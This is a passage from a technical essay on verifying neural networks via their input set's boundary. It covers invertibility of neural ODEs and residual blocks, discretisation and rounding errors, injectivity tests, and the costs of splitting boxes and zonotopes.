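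Without the Lipschitz condition, solutions can merge. An example is $dz/dt = -2\sqrt{z}$ for $z \ge 0$, where the square root has no Lipschitz constant at 0 because it is infinitely steep there. The solution that starts at 1 is $(1-t)^2$, which reaches 0 at time 1. The solution that starts at 0.25 reaches 0 at time 0.5 and stays there. Both are at 0 at $T = 1$, so the output doesn't determine the input.

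With the condition, two solutions can never be in the same place at the same time. If they were, integrating backwards from the meeting point would have to lead to two different starting points, although only one solution passes through it. (They may pass through the same place at different times.)

Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019), in *Augmented Neural ODEs*, use this to prove that the flow $\varphi$, the map from $x$ to $z(T)$, is a homeomorphism:

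- $\varphi$ is continuous. The distance between two solutions grows at a rate of at most $C$ times the distance itself, so over time $T$ it grows by a factor of at most $e^{CT}$. This is Grönwall's lemma.
- $\varphi$ is one-to-one, because two solutions that start apart stay apart.
- The inverse is continuous. To compute it, start at the output and integrate backwards. The reversed equation has the same constant $C$, so the same bound applies.

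The proof doesn't show explicitly why every point $y$ is an output, but integrating backwards from $y$ to time 0 gives an input that leads to $y$. The boundary check doesn't require this step, but the obstacle test does because it starts from an arbitrary point in the obstacle.

### The flow and the program that approximates it

A computer can't follow the exact solution, so it uses a numerical solver. The simplest is Euler's method, which moves in a straight line for a short time $h$ and then looks up the new direction. When $f$ doesn't depend on $t$, one step is

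$$x \;\mapsto\; x + h f(x).$$

This is a residual block with $g = hf$, so it is invertible if $h\,\mathrm{Lip}(f) < 1$. Larger steps may not be invertible, even though the flow they approximate always is.

The equation $dz/dt = -2\tanh z$ with $T = 1$ is a good test case because its exact solution satisfies $\sinh z(t) = e^{-2t}\sinh z(0)$. One Euler step with $h = 1$ gives the folding block $x - 2\tanh x$, while four steps with $h = 0.25$ apply the invertible block $x - 0.5\tanh x$ four times.

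| Input | Exact flow | Four Euler steps | One Euler step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.090 | −0.523 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 0.378 | 0.072 |

The output of the single step falls and then rises, so the map is not one-to-one. Suppose the input set is $[0, 2]$ and the safe set is $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The endpoints map to 0 and 0.072, so the boundary check passes, but the input 1 maps to −0.523, which is outside the safe set. The boundary check is valid for four steps, but their outputs still differ from the exact flow's, so a proof about the flow would not apply to the program.

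Trained models do run into this problem. In *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (2020, published as *ResNet After All*), Ott, Hennig and colleagues trained neural ODEs with different step sizes and then swapped in a more accurate solver. If a model really represents a differential equation, a better solver should not make it perform worse. On a synthetic task about a particle rolling into one of three valleys, a model trained with steps of 1/256 had smooth paths that never crossed, but the paths did cross with steps of 1/8. Models trained with coarse steps lost accuracy sharply when the solver improved, because training had fitted $f$ to the errors of the original solver.

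Ott and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Each dataset had a critical step size below which changing the solver made no difference, as long as the new solver was at least as accurate as the old one. Above that step size, the discrete program classifies well but the flow is a different, less accurate function, so a safety proof for the flow does not cover the program.

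A computed map can be one-to-one even if its paths cross. One Euler step for $f(x) = -3x$ with $h = 1$ gives $-2x$. The straight paths from 1 to −2 and from −1 to 2 cross, which cannot happen in an exact flow on a line, but multiplication by −2 is still a homeomorphism, so the boundary check works on it. For a fixed-step solver, it therefore makes sense to check whether each step is invertible instead of relying on the differential equation.

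Adaptive solvers are harder to handle. They estimate their own error and shorten the step when it exceeds a tolerance, so different inputs can get different numbers of steps. The output can jump where the number of steps changes, so the computed map may not be continuous and therefore may not be a homeomorphism. The jumps are small if the solver controls its error well, but Dupont and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001, far above rounding error. They also report neural ODEs that fitted the training data so tightly that the solver needed steps smaller than the machine could represent.

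### Carrying a proof across the gap

If we can bound the distance between a program and the flow, we can still use the flow to prove something about the program. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) proves a general bound proportional to the step size. But even a deep residual network isn't always close to a neural ODE. According to Sander, Ablin and Peyré's *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022), the gap doesn't necessarily shrink as the number of layers grows, unless the corrections change smoothly from one layer to the next.

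For a single residual block, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, derive a bound tight enough for verification. They compare the block $x + f(x)$ with the flow $\varphi$ of $dz/dt = f(z)$ at time 1. By Taylor's theorem, the difference is the second-order remainder,

$$\varphi(x) - (x + f(x)) = \tfrac{1}{2} f'(z(t^*))\, f(z(t^*)),$$

for some unknown time $t^*$ between 0 and 1, where $f'$ is the Jacobian of $f$. They enclose all the states that the flow can pass through between times 0 and 1, and then enclose the values of $\frac12 f' f$ on that set. Adding this error set to an enclosure of the block's outputs gives an enclosure of the flow's outputs. To go the other way, one adds the error set with its sign reversed.

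The formula isn't quite right in more than one dimension, because each coordinate may need its own $t^*$. The method still works because the integral form of the remainder makes the error a weighted average of $\frac12 f' f$ along the path. Any convex enclosure of those values, such as the box Sayed and colleagues use in their experiment, therefore contains the error.

The experiment has five state variables and a tanh network for $f$. The error box extends at most 0.064 in any direction. The earlier bound by Sander and colleagues, adapted to the same setting, gives 0.64 in every direction, which makes a cube with about 16 million times the volume of the box. The safety proof succeeded with the small box, both from the residual block to the flow and from the flow to the residual block, but failed both ways with the large cube.

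This example also shows how different the two maps can be. The flow is a homeomorphism, as always. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is 3.62 in the norm that the paper uses, so the test $L < 1$ says nothing about the block. Working out the block's Jacobian from the published weights settles the matter. Its determinant is about 0.57 at the origin, but about −0.59 where the third coordinate is 0 and the fourth and fifth are large. A continuous one-to-one map can't preserve orientation in one place and reverse it in another, so the block is not one-to-one on the whole space. (It may still be one-to-one on the small input box of the experiment.)

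Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this error bound and a boundary-based method for neural ODEs as separate parts of a doctoral thesis. The two could be combined because the flow is a homeomorphism at every time, so convex enclosures of the boundary's path also contain the interior's path. One can therefore compute both the flow's outputs and the error set from the boundary alone, then transfer the result to a residual block that need not be invertible.

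In the test case above, the flow maps $[0, 2]$ to $[0, 0.473]$, and $\frac12 f'f$ lies between 0 and 0.770. The outputs of the single Euler step must therefore lie in $[-0.770, 0.473]$. The true range is about $[-0.533, 0.072]$, so the bound is correct but loose. Applying the boundary check directly to the Euler step would have missed most of the true range.

### Rounding errors

A block that is exactly invertible in theory can stop being invertible in floating-point arithmetic, which stores only a limited number of digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an affine coupling block that multiplies $x_2$ by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After nine such blocks, the exact outputs for $x_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ differ by $10^{-9}$. Neighbouring single-precision numbers in that range are about $1.5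 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the program will usually store the same number for both inputs. The computed map is then no longer one-to-one, and trying to invert it magnifies rounding errors by a factor of a billion.

How much a block can magnify errors depends on its Lipschitz constants in the two directions, for which the 2020 paper collects these bounds:

| Block | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
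| Residual block with $L < 1$ | $1 + L$ | $1/(1-L)$ |
| Additive coupling, $y_2 = x_2 + t(x_1)$ | $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(t)$ | $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(t)$ |
| Affine coupling | Only on bounded sets | Only on bounded sets |
| Neural ODE over time $T$ | $e^{CT}$ | $e^{CT}$ |

The difference is visible in large models. Behrmann and colleagues tested Glow, an image generator built from affine coupling blocks and trained on CIFAR-10, by trying to recover input images from its outputs. This worked for CIFAR-10 images, but the inverse overflowed to infinity on every image of random noise and on 25% to 39% of the images in three collections of other photographs and textures. A generator built from invertible residual blocks did not overflow on any of these sets.

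The boundary check itself never computes an inverse, so an exploding inverse doesn't invalidate it. The check proves a statement about the network in exact arithmetic. To get from there to the program, one needs a bound $\rho$ on the forward rounding error and a margin of at least $\rho$ between the proved outputs and the edge of the safe set. For $T$ residual blocks, each adding a rounding error of at most $u$, the total is at most

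$$\rho = u\,\frac{(1+L)^T - 1}{L}.$$

With ten blocks, $L = 0.9$ and $u = 10^{-6}$, that is about 0.0007. We can't avoid this extra step by applying the topological argument directly to the program, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers and a finite set of points has no interior.

### What these networks can't do

Invertibility restricts what a network can learn, and this restriction is closely tied to why the boundary check works. Dupont and colleagues consider the task of assigning a score of −1 to points in a disc and 1 to points in a ring around it, with a gap between the two. They prove that no neural ODE followed by a linear function that turns its final state into a score can do this exactly.

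Their proof uses only the fact that the flow is a homeomorphism, so it also covers invertible residual networks and coupling networks. The result also follows from the maximum principle in the previous section. The score is 1 everywhere on the inner edge of the ring, so it can't drop to −1 in the area that edge encloses.

In practice, training uses only finitely many points, and a flow can squeeze the disc out through gaps between them. In two dimensions, neural ODEs eventually learned a fair approximation this way, but the flow became so contorted that the solver needed many more steps. In one dimension, they couldn't approximate the function at all, whereas ordinary residual networks learned it easily.

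Flows also can't reverse orientation. No flow on a line can swap 1 and −1, because the two paths would have to meet. When Dupont and colleagues trained a flow to make this swap, it sent every input to zero, which minimises the average squared error. Invertible residual blocks have the same limitation, because the determinant of their Jacobian is always positive if $L < 1$, as Behrmann and colleagues prove. The small tanh network from the first section reverses the orientation of the unit square, so no neural ODE on the plane and no chain of residual blocks with $L < 1$ can reproduce it without an extra layer that reflects the plane.

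Limiting the norms often reduces accuracy on real tasks only modestly. On CIFAR-10, Behrmann and colleagues measured an error of 6.69% with no limit, 6.78% with $c = 0.9$ and 8.71% with $c = 0.5$. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the corresponding errors were 23.97%, 24.58% and 29.45%.

These figures are less encouraging for the boundary check than they look. An invertible network must keep the number of dimensions the same throughout. (A linear layer at the end may reduce it, and under certain conditions the resulting map is still open.) To give their classifiers more dimensions to work with, Behrmann and colleagues added 13 channels of zeros to the three colour channels of each image. The padded network is still invertible, but every point in the set of padded images is a boundary point, as with the flat square in the previous section, so checking the boundary means checking the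 whole set. Neural ODEs with added dimensions have the same drawback. Removing the padding from the CIFAR-10 classifiers lowered their accuracy by about 2%.

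## Testing whether an ordinary network is invertible

Most trained networks aren't designed to be invertible, so before using the boundary check, we have to test whether the network is invertible on the input set. For networks with smooth activation functions, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to bound the determinant of the Jacobian over the set. If the bounds exclude zero, they conclude that the network is a homeomorphism there. This conclusion doesn't always follow, but safety proofs that rely on it are still sound. ReLU networks need a different test, which searches for two inputs with the same output.

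### The interval Jacobian test

For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, the chain rule gives

$$J(x) = W_2\, D(x)\, W_1,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the tanh at each hidden neuron.

Take the small tanh network on the unit square again. The input to its first hidden neuron ranges over $[-0.535, 1.184]$, so the slope there lies between 0.313 and 1. Bounding the other four slopes in the same way and combining them with the weights gives an interval for each entry of the Jacobian:

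$$J \in \begin{pmatrix} [-0.89,\ 1.43] & [-2.07,\ -0.47] \\ [-3.25,\ -0.78] & [-0.85,\ 1.18] \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $J_{11}J_{22} - J_{12}J_{21}$. The product $J_{11}J_{22}$ lies in $[-1.22, 1.69]$ and $J_{12}J_{21}$ in $[0.37, 6.74]$, so the determinant lies in $[-7.96, 1.33]$. This interval contains zero, so the test fails.

The test passes on smaller boxes, such as the corner cell $[0, 0.1]^2$, where the same calculation puts the determinant between −2.57 and −1.49. Liang and colleagues report that interval arithmetic proves the determinant non-zero on the whole square, which must have taken a finer calculation than this one. The obvious way to refine it is to split the square into cells and test each one, but this changes what the test proves.

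### Local and global invertibility

Liang and colleagues justify their test with the inverse function theorem. According to this theorem, if the determinant is non-zero at $x$, the network is one-to-one on some small ball around $x$. It doesn't rule out that two inputs further apart have the same output. The standard example is

$$E(x, y) = (e^x \cos y,\; e^x \sin y).$$

Its determinant is $e^{2x}$, which is positive everywhere. But adding $2\pi$ to $y$ doesn't change the output, so $E$ is not one-to-one on the box $[0,1] \times [0,7]$.

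*Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (Lipson, 2007) gives another example, from David Gale and Hukukane Nikaidô. The map $(e^{2x} - y^2 + 3,\; 4e^{2x}y - y^3)$ has the Jacobian determinant $2e^{2x}(4e^{2x} + 5y^2)$, which is always positive, but it sends both (0, 2) and (0, −2) to (0, 0).

Splitting matters because the test proves more when a single box passes it. Feliu, Müller and Regensburger (2019), in *Characterizing injectivity of classes of maps via classes of matrices*, show that if the entrywise intervals over a box contain no singular matrix, the map is one-to-one on that box. To see why, take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the box and apply the mean value theorem to each output separately. This gives

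$$N(x) - N(x') = M\,(x - x'),$$

where each row of $M$ is a row of the Jacobian at some point between $x$ and $x'$. The rows can come from different points, so $M$ need not be the Jacobian anywhere, but its entries all lie in the intervals. $M$ is therefore non-singular, and the two outputs differ.

The conclusion of Liang and colleagues is correct for a single box that passes, but it can be wrong for a union of cells that pass separately, because the argument doesn't cover pairs of inputs from different cells. For example, if $[0,1] \times [0,7]$ is divided into small enough cells, every cell passes for the map $E$, but $E$ still maps some different inputs to the same output.

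### Why the safety proof survives

If the Jacobian determinant is non-zero throughout the interior of $X$, the network is still an open map there, and the soundness theorem requires only openness. Openness is a local property, so we can prove it one cell at a time.

For example, $E$ wraps the box $[0,1] \times [0,7]$ slightly more than once around a ring, much like the angle-doubling map discussed earlier, and the boundary check is still valid.

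### Conditions that guarantee one-to-one behaviour

By the Gale–Nikaidô theorem, a differentiable map from a box in $\mathbb{R}^n$ to $\mathbb{R}^n$ is one-to-one if all principal minors of its Jacobian $J$ are positive at every point of the box. A principal minor of a square matrix is the determinant of a smaller matrix formed by keeping only some of the rows and the columns with the same numbers. For two inputs, the condition is that $J_{11}$, $J_{22}$ and the determinant of $J$ are all positive. Gale and Nikaidô's own counterexample violates this condition, since the lower right entry of its Jacobian, $4e^{2x} - 3y^2$, is −8 at (0, 2).

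Lipson outlines the proof. The main step is to show that if $a \ge b$ and $F(a) \le F(b)$ in every coordinate, then $a = b$. If $F(a) = F(b)$ for two points $a$ and $b$ in the box, we can reverse the sign of each input where $a$ has the smaller coordinate, along with the sign of the output with the same number. This leaves all the principal minors unchanged and makes $a \ge b$ in every coordinate, so $a = b$ by the main step.

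The theorem's condition applies to each point separately, so a verifier can check it cell by cell and still get a result for the whole box. In the tanh network, the intervals above show that $J_{12}$ and $J_{21}$ are negative on the whole square. Swapping the two outputs and reversing both their signs doesn't affect whether the network is one-to-one. The new diagonal entries are $-J_{21}$ and $-J_{12}$, both positive, and the new determinant is $-\det J$. Since $\det J$ is negative in the corner cell and, according to Liang and colleagues, never zero, the new determinant is positive everywhere, so the network is one-to-one on the square.

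A sharper calculation proves this without any splitting. For any two inputs,

$$N(x) - N(x') = W_2\, \bar{D}\, W_1 (x - x'),$$

where $\bar{D}$ contains each neuron's average slope between the two inputs. These averages lie in the same intervals as the slopes themselves. The determinant of $W_2 \bar{D} W_1$ is linear in each slope if the others are fixed, so its extreme values occur where every slope is at one end of its interval. The 32 combinations give values between −6.67 and −0.39, which exclude zero. The entrywise test failed because it allowed one neuron to have different slopes in different entries of the Jacobian.

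Feliu and colleagues prove a general rule for composed maps that justifies this calculation. Their framework doesn't require derivatives, so for ReLU neurons we can use average slopes, which lie between 0 and 1. But the test will often fail for ReLU, because the product becomes singular if too many slopes can be zero.

The Jacobian has $2^n - 1$ principal minors, or 4,095 for twelve inputs. A simpler condition, also due to Gale and Nikaidô, is that $v \cdot J(x)v > 0$ for every non-zero vector $v$ and every $x$ in a convex region. Moving from $x'$ to a different point $x$ then increases the output's component in the direction $x - x'$, so the two outputs differ. Residual blocks with $L < 1$ satisfy this condition. According to *Uniqueness criteria in multi-energy CT* (2020), simple iterative methods provably converge to the inverse if the condition holds everywhere, but no known algorithm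 has such a guarantee if all we know is that the principal minors are positive.

### When the inverse itself matters

The test for a bounded obstacle, described in the section on why boundary checking works, needs more than openness because it involves finding the input that produces a given point $p$. Suppose the network is $E$, the input set is $[0,1] \times [0,7]$ and $p = (-1.65, 0)$. The inputs $(0.5, \pi)$ and $(0.5, 3\pi)$ both map to $p$ (to two decimals), but only $(0.5, \pi)$ lies in the input set. If a numerical solver finds $(0.5, 3\pi)$, we would wrongly conclude that no input in the set reaches the obstacle.

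The interval Newton method avoids this error by solving $N(x) = p$ on a specific box. It needs an interval Jacobian $\mathbf{J}$ over the box that contains no singular matrix. Starting from any point $x_0$ in the box, it computes an enclosure of

$$x_0 - \mathbf{J}^{-1}\,(N(x_0) - p).$$

By the mean value argument above, every solution in the box lies in this enclosure. If the enclosure does not intersect the box, the box contains no solution. If the enclosure lies inside the box, the box contains exactly one solution, by a theorem stated in *Computer Assisted Proof of Drift Orbits Along Normally Hyperbolic Manifolds* (2021). For the residual block $x - 0.5\tanh x$ and $p = 1$, starting at 1.45 in the interval $[1.4, 1.5]$ gives the enclosure $[1.4475, 1.4477]$, which proves that exactly one input in $[1.4, 1.5]$ has the output 1. If the interval Jacobian over all of $X$ is too coarse, we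 can run the method on each cell, but then we lose the advantage of working only on the boundary.

### Searching for a collision in ReLU networks

Liang and colleagues don't apply the determinant test to ReLU networks because these have kinks where the derivative doesn't exist. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, instead look directly for two inputs with the same output. They solve

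$$\max \|x - x'\| \quad \text{subject to } x, x' \in X, \; N(x) = N(x').$$

Any pair with $x = x'$ is feasible, so the maximum is at least zero. It is zero if and only if the network is one-to-one on $X$. Otherwise the solution is a pair of different inputs with the same output, which anyone can check by running the network on both.

Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU neuron lies between known bounds $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Cui and colleagues describe its output $a$ with a variable $t$ that can only be 0 or 1:

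$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge z, \quad a \le z - l(1-t), \quad a \le ut.$$

If $t = 1$, these inequalities force $a = z$, and if $t = 0$, they force $a = 0$. The problem then has only linear constraints on continuous and binary variables, so it is a mixed-integer linear program if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. The program contains two copies of the network, one for each input. If the network has $n_0$ input coordinates and $n$ hidden neurons, the program has $2(n_0 + n)$ binary variables.

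Cui and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi and searched for the largest box around a chosen point on which the network is one-to-one. Their test networks were small:

- A random network with one input, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output needs 42 binary variables. Around the input −1, it is one-to-one up to a distance of 0.322.
- They trained networks to imitate time steps of the Brusselator, a model of an oscillating chemical reaction with two state variables. The certified square around a test point extended just to the nearest place where the determinant changes sign, as it should.
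- A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and two outputs, trained on the Van der Pol oscillator, needs 132 binary variables. It is one-to-one on the square $[-3.08, 3.08]^2$, which covers its training region $[-3, 3]^2$.

They also made nine compressed copies of the Van der Pol network by setting 40% to 60% of the weights to zero. For each copy, they measured the distance from the origin within which the copy's output determines the original's output. This distance was at least 3.1 for eight copies and 2.65 for the ninth. Since the original is one-to-one up to a distance of 3.08, the eight copies are also one-to-one in the training region, but the ninth must map some pair of different inputs there to the same output. A certificate that a network is one-to-one therefore may not hold for a compressed version.

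Cui and colleagues give no run times for these networks. They timed the method on random single-layer invertible residual networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per run, and plotted the medians. The number of inputs affected the time more than the number of hidden neurons did. They name larger networks and smooth activations such as tanh as future work. The solver works to a numerical tolerance, so a reported maximum of zero is not quite a proof.

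### What a failed test means

The determinant test gets weaker as networks get deeper, because the Jacobian becomes a product of many interval matrices and their overestimation compounds. The test also loses precision beyond two dimensions, because entries appear more than once in the determinant and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as independent. Deciding exactly whether an interval matrix contains a singular matrix is NP-hard. Liang and colleagues call the determinant calculation "simple and efficient" in one place but "computationally prohibitive" in practice elsewhere, and they concede in their conclusion that their intervals are coarse.

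If the interval contains zero, the determinant may still be non-zero everywhere, as with the tanh network on the whole unit square. Even if the determinant is zero somewhere, the network may still be invertible, just as $x^3$ is a homeomorphism of the line despite having slope zero at 0.

Liang and colleagues nevertheless treat a failed interval test as proof that the network in one of their examples is not invertible. The network has two inputs, sigmoid hidden layers of four and three neurons, and two outputs, and the input set is $[-0.5, 0.5]^2$. Their conclusion is correct, but for a different reason. With the published weights, the Jacobian determinant is about 0.0014 at the centre of the square and −0.0021 at the corner (−0.5, −0.5). Because the sign changes, the network can't be one-to-one on the square, by the same orientation argument as for the residual block in the previous section.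 Evaluating the determinant at a few points takes almost no time, so it makes sense to do this before any interval calculation.

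## How the boundary computation runs and what it saves

Once we know that a network is one-to-one on the input set, or at least open on its interior, the safety check itself is short. Liang and colleagues describe the first three steps below as their basic algorithm and suggest splitting as an optional refinement:

1. List the pieces that make up the boundary of $X$.
2. Enclose the outputs of each piece with any existing reachability tool.
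3. If every enclosure lies in $S$, return "Safe".
4. Otherwise, split the pieces whose enclosures stick out of $S$ and go back to step 2. If time runs out, return "Unknown".

For a box, the first step takes almost no work, because each of the $2n$ facets fixes one coordinate at its lower or upper limit. A facet is a box with one interval of width zero, so a tool that accepts boxes also accepts facets.

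For the small tanh network on the unit square, the pieces are the four edges. Interval arithmetic encloses their outputs as follows:

| Edge | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | [−3.56, −2.59] | [0.85, 2.15] |
| $x_1 = 1$ | [−3.72, −1.89] | [−1.91, 0.48] |
| $x_2 = 0$ | [−3.58, −0.93] | [−0.97, 1.65] |
| $x_2 = 1$ | [−4.73, −2.53] | [−0.69, 1.58] |

The safe set is $[-3.85, -1.85] \times [-0.9, 1.7]$, so all four edges fail the check. Leaving out the interior has gained us very little so far, because the smallest box around the four enclosures, $[-4.73, -0.93] \times [-1.91, 2.15]$, is hardly smaller than the enclosure of the whole square.

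The gain comes from splitting. If we cut the edge $x_2 = 0$ in the middle, the half with $x_1 \le 0.5$ has the enclosure $[-3.07, -1.87] \times [0.42, 1.59]$. This enclosure lies in $S$, so that half needs no more work. The enclosure of the other half still reaches −1.40 in the first output, so we have to split that half again.

Splitting eventually succeeds if the outputs of boundary inputs all lie inside $S$ with some margin and the tool's error shrinks to zero with the size of the pieces. For differential equations, the documentation of *Set-boundary based Reachability Analysis Toolbox in Python* also recommends shorter time steps and higher-order Taylor expansions to tighten the enclosure.

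### Using existing tools

According to *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018), the set-boundary method applies existing reachability methods to the boundary of the initial set, and it helps most with large initial sets and long time horizons. The Python toolbox has a function that extracts the boundary of a box, and it then runs the same reachability algorithm on the boundary pieces as it would on the whole box. In the toolbox's neural ODE example, with the input set $[0,1] \times [-0.5, 0.5]$, the enclosure computed from the whole set blows up by time 1.5, but the one computed from the boundary doesn't.

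The boundary computation does not require a particular tool. In their extended version, Liang and colleagues use zonotopes for neural ODEs and polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides, for ordinary networks. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) combines the boundary with an interval-based method.

The pieces of the boundary don't depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel. This makes up for some of the extra work of enclosing $2n$ facets instead of one box. The cells of a split input set are just as independent, so parallel processing gives the boundary method no advantage over splitting the whole set.

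### Extracting the facets of a zonotope

The input set may also be a zonotope, for example if a verifier has propagated a zonotope through the first few layers and uses only its boundary from there on. Earlier work on differential equations covered such boundaries with many small boxes, which was slow and made the result less precise because the boxes also contained points off the boundary. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis*, extract the zonotope's facets exactly. They compute inner approximations from these facets, which can also be used for a safety check.

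Take a zonotope in $n$ dimensions with centre $c$ and generators $g_1, \dots, g_p$. Any $n-1$ linearly independent generators span a flat direction in which a facet can lie. Let $v$ be a vector perpendicular to all of them. A point of the zonotope satisfies

$$v \cdot x = v \cdot c + \varepsilon_1\, v \cdot g_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_p\, v \cdot g_p,$$

and the facet consists of the points where this is largest. So if $v \cdot g_j$ is positive, $\varepsilon_j$ must be 1, and we add $g_j$ to the centre. If it is negative, $\varepsilon_j$ must be −1, and we subtract $g_j$. If it is zero, $\varepsilon_j$ can take any value, and $g_j$ is one of the facet's own generators. Reversing all the signs gives the opposite facet.

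Ren and colleagues work through an example with centre (4, 4, 2) and four generators: $g_1 = (1,0,0)$, $g_2 = (0,1,0)$, $g_3 = (1,1,0)$ and $g_4 = (0,0,1)$. The set is a prism with a hexagonal base. There are six pairs of generators. The vector (0, 0, 1) is perpendicular to $g_1$ and $g_2$ and also to $g_3$, so these three generators form a hexagonal facet. Adding or subtracting $g_4$ puts the centres of the two hexagons at (4, 4, 3) and (4, 4, 1). The pairs $g_1, g_3$ and $g_2, g_3$ would give the same hexagons, so the algorithm skips them. The three pairs that include $g_4$ give two parallelograms each, for a total of eight facets.

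The paper bounds the number of facets by $\binom{p}{n-1}$, the number of ways to choose $n-1$ generators. This is too small by a factor of 2, since every choice can give two facets. For the prism it would allow only six. The correct bound is

$$2\binom{p}{n-1},$$

and a zonotope reaches it if no $n$ of its generators are linearly dependent.

A box has $p = n$ generators, so the formula gives $2n$ facets, but the number rises steeply as generators are added. In a network with ten neurons in every layer, the input box has 10 generators and 20 facets. Each tanh layer can add as many as ten generators, one for the error at each neuron. There can be 335,920 facets after one layer and about 28.6 million after two. Enclosing the zonotope in a box and using that box's 20 facets is then more practical, although the box is looser.

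### Splitting a zonotope without overlap

The usual way to split a zonotope is to halve one generator and make two copies, with their centres shifted in opposite directions by half the original generator. For a box, this gives two halves that share only a face. With more generators than dimensions, the two parts can overlap. For example, the hexagon with generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has area 12. Splitting it along the third generator gives two hexagons of area 8 each, which overlap in an area of 4. The tool has to propagate the overlap twice, and repeated splitting makes this worse, though it doesn't invalidate a proof.

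Ren and colleagues instead cut the zonotope into tiles. They choose a generator and push the facets on one side inwards along it, by twice the generator's length. Each facet sweeps out one tile as it moves, leaving a smaller zonotope without that generator. They repeat this with the smaller zonotope until only $n$ generators are left. The hexagon splits into three parallelograms of area 4, and the prism splits into three parallelepipeds in the same way.

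The method refines a facet by treating it as a zonotope in its own $(n-1)$-dimensional space, tiling it there and mapping the tiles back. The tiling can be stopped at any stage to limit the number of pieces. It doesn't divide a facet of a box, because such a facet has no more generators than dimensions, but an ordinary grid can divide the facet without overlap.

### A square that turns twice

A linear map is the easiest case for comparing how much splitting the boundary needs with how much the whole set needs. Suppose the input set is the square $[-1,1]^2$ and the network has two layers that each rotate the plane by 45 degrees. Together they rotate the square by 90 degrees, so the reachable set is again $[-1,1]^2$.

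Suppose the verifier draws an upright box around the result after each layer. Because of the wrapping effect, each 45-degree turn multiplies the width of the box by $\sqrt2$. The final enclosure is therefore $[-2,2]^2$, which has four times the area of the reachable set.

Now divide each axis into $k$ slices, which gives $k^2$ square cells. Each cell has half-width $1/k$, and its enclosure after two layers has half-width $2/k$. The centres of the outermost cells are at a distance of $1 - 1/k$ from the middle, so the union of all the enclosures reaches out to

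$$1 - \tfrac1k + \tfrac2k = 1 + \tfrac1k.$$

The boundary computation divides each of the four edges into $k$ pieces of half-length $1/k$. The first rotation tilts each piece by 45 degrees, so the box around it has half-width $1/(k\sqrt2)$ in both directions. The second rotation and its box multiply that half-width by $\sqrt2$, giving $1/k$. The centre of the piece ends up on an edge of the true square, at a distance of 1, so the enclosure again reaches $1 + 1/k$.

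| Slices per axis | Cells of the whole square | Pieces of the boundary | Half-width of the enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 400 | 1.01 |

Both methods give the same half-width, and without splitting, the boundary costs four times as much for no gain. At 100 slices, it costs 25 times less. (Zonotopes would enclose both rotations exactly without any splitting, so this comparison only applies to boxes.)

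The counts in the last row match those in Liang and colleagues' example with the small tanh network, which they verified by dividing the unit square into $10^4$ equal cells, or its boundary into 400 equal pieces. Estimates from the published weights suggest that fewer would be enough. With 40 slices per axis for either method, there would be 1,600 cells or 160 pieces, and the saving would be a factor of 10 instead of 25.

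### Counting pieces in higher dimensions

In $n$ dimensions, $k$ slices per axis divide a box into $k^n$ cells. They divide each facet into $k^{n-1}$ pieces, so the boundary has

$$2n\,k^{n-1}$$

pieces. Dividing one number by the other shows that the boundary has $2n/k$ times as many pieces as the whole set has cells. If both methods need the same $k$, the boundary is cheaper only when $k$ is greater than $2n$.

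At the break-even point, both methods have to process $(2n)^n$ pieces:

| Inputs | Slices per axis at break-even | Pieces at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 216 |
| 4 | 8 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 12 | about 3 million |
| 12 | 24 | about $3.7 \times 10^{16}$ |

When a network has only two or three inputs, a verifier may well need more slices than the break-even number, and checking only the boundary then saves work. With twelve inputs, reaching that number would require more pieces than any computer could process. Checking the boundary removes one dimension, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

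### Why the boundary can need fewer slices

Assuming equal $k$ is too pessimistic for many nonlinear networks. A piece of a facet has no thickness in one direction, so each neuron's input varies less over it than over a cell of the same width. The error from enclosing a smooth activation function in a band around a straight line grows roughly with the square of that variation.

For example, take a neuron that adds its $n$ inputs and squares the sum. Over a cell of side $s$, the sum varies by $ns$, and the narrowest band around the curve has a height of $(ns)^2/4$. Over a facet piece of side $s$, one input is fixed, so the height is $((n-1)s)^2/4$. The facet piece's band is a quarter as high as the cell's with two inputs and 84% as high with twelve.

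The facet pieces can therefore be longer by a factor of $n/(n-1)$ for the same error at this neuron. This halves the number of boundary pieces for two inputs, and the reduction factor approaches $e \approx 2.72$ as the number of inputs grows. For twelve inputs, the break-even point falls from 24 slices per axis to about 9, which is still far too many to be practical.

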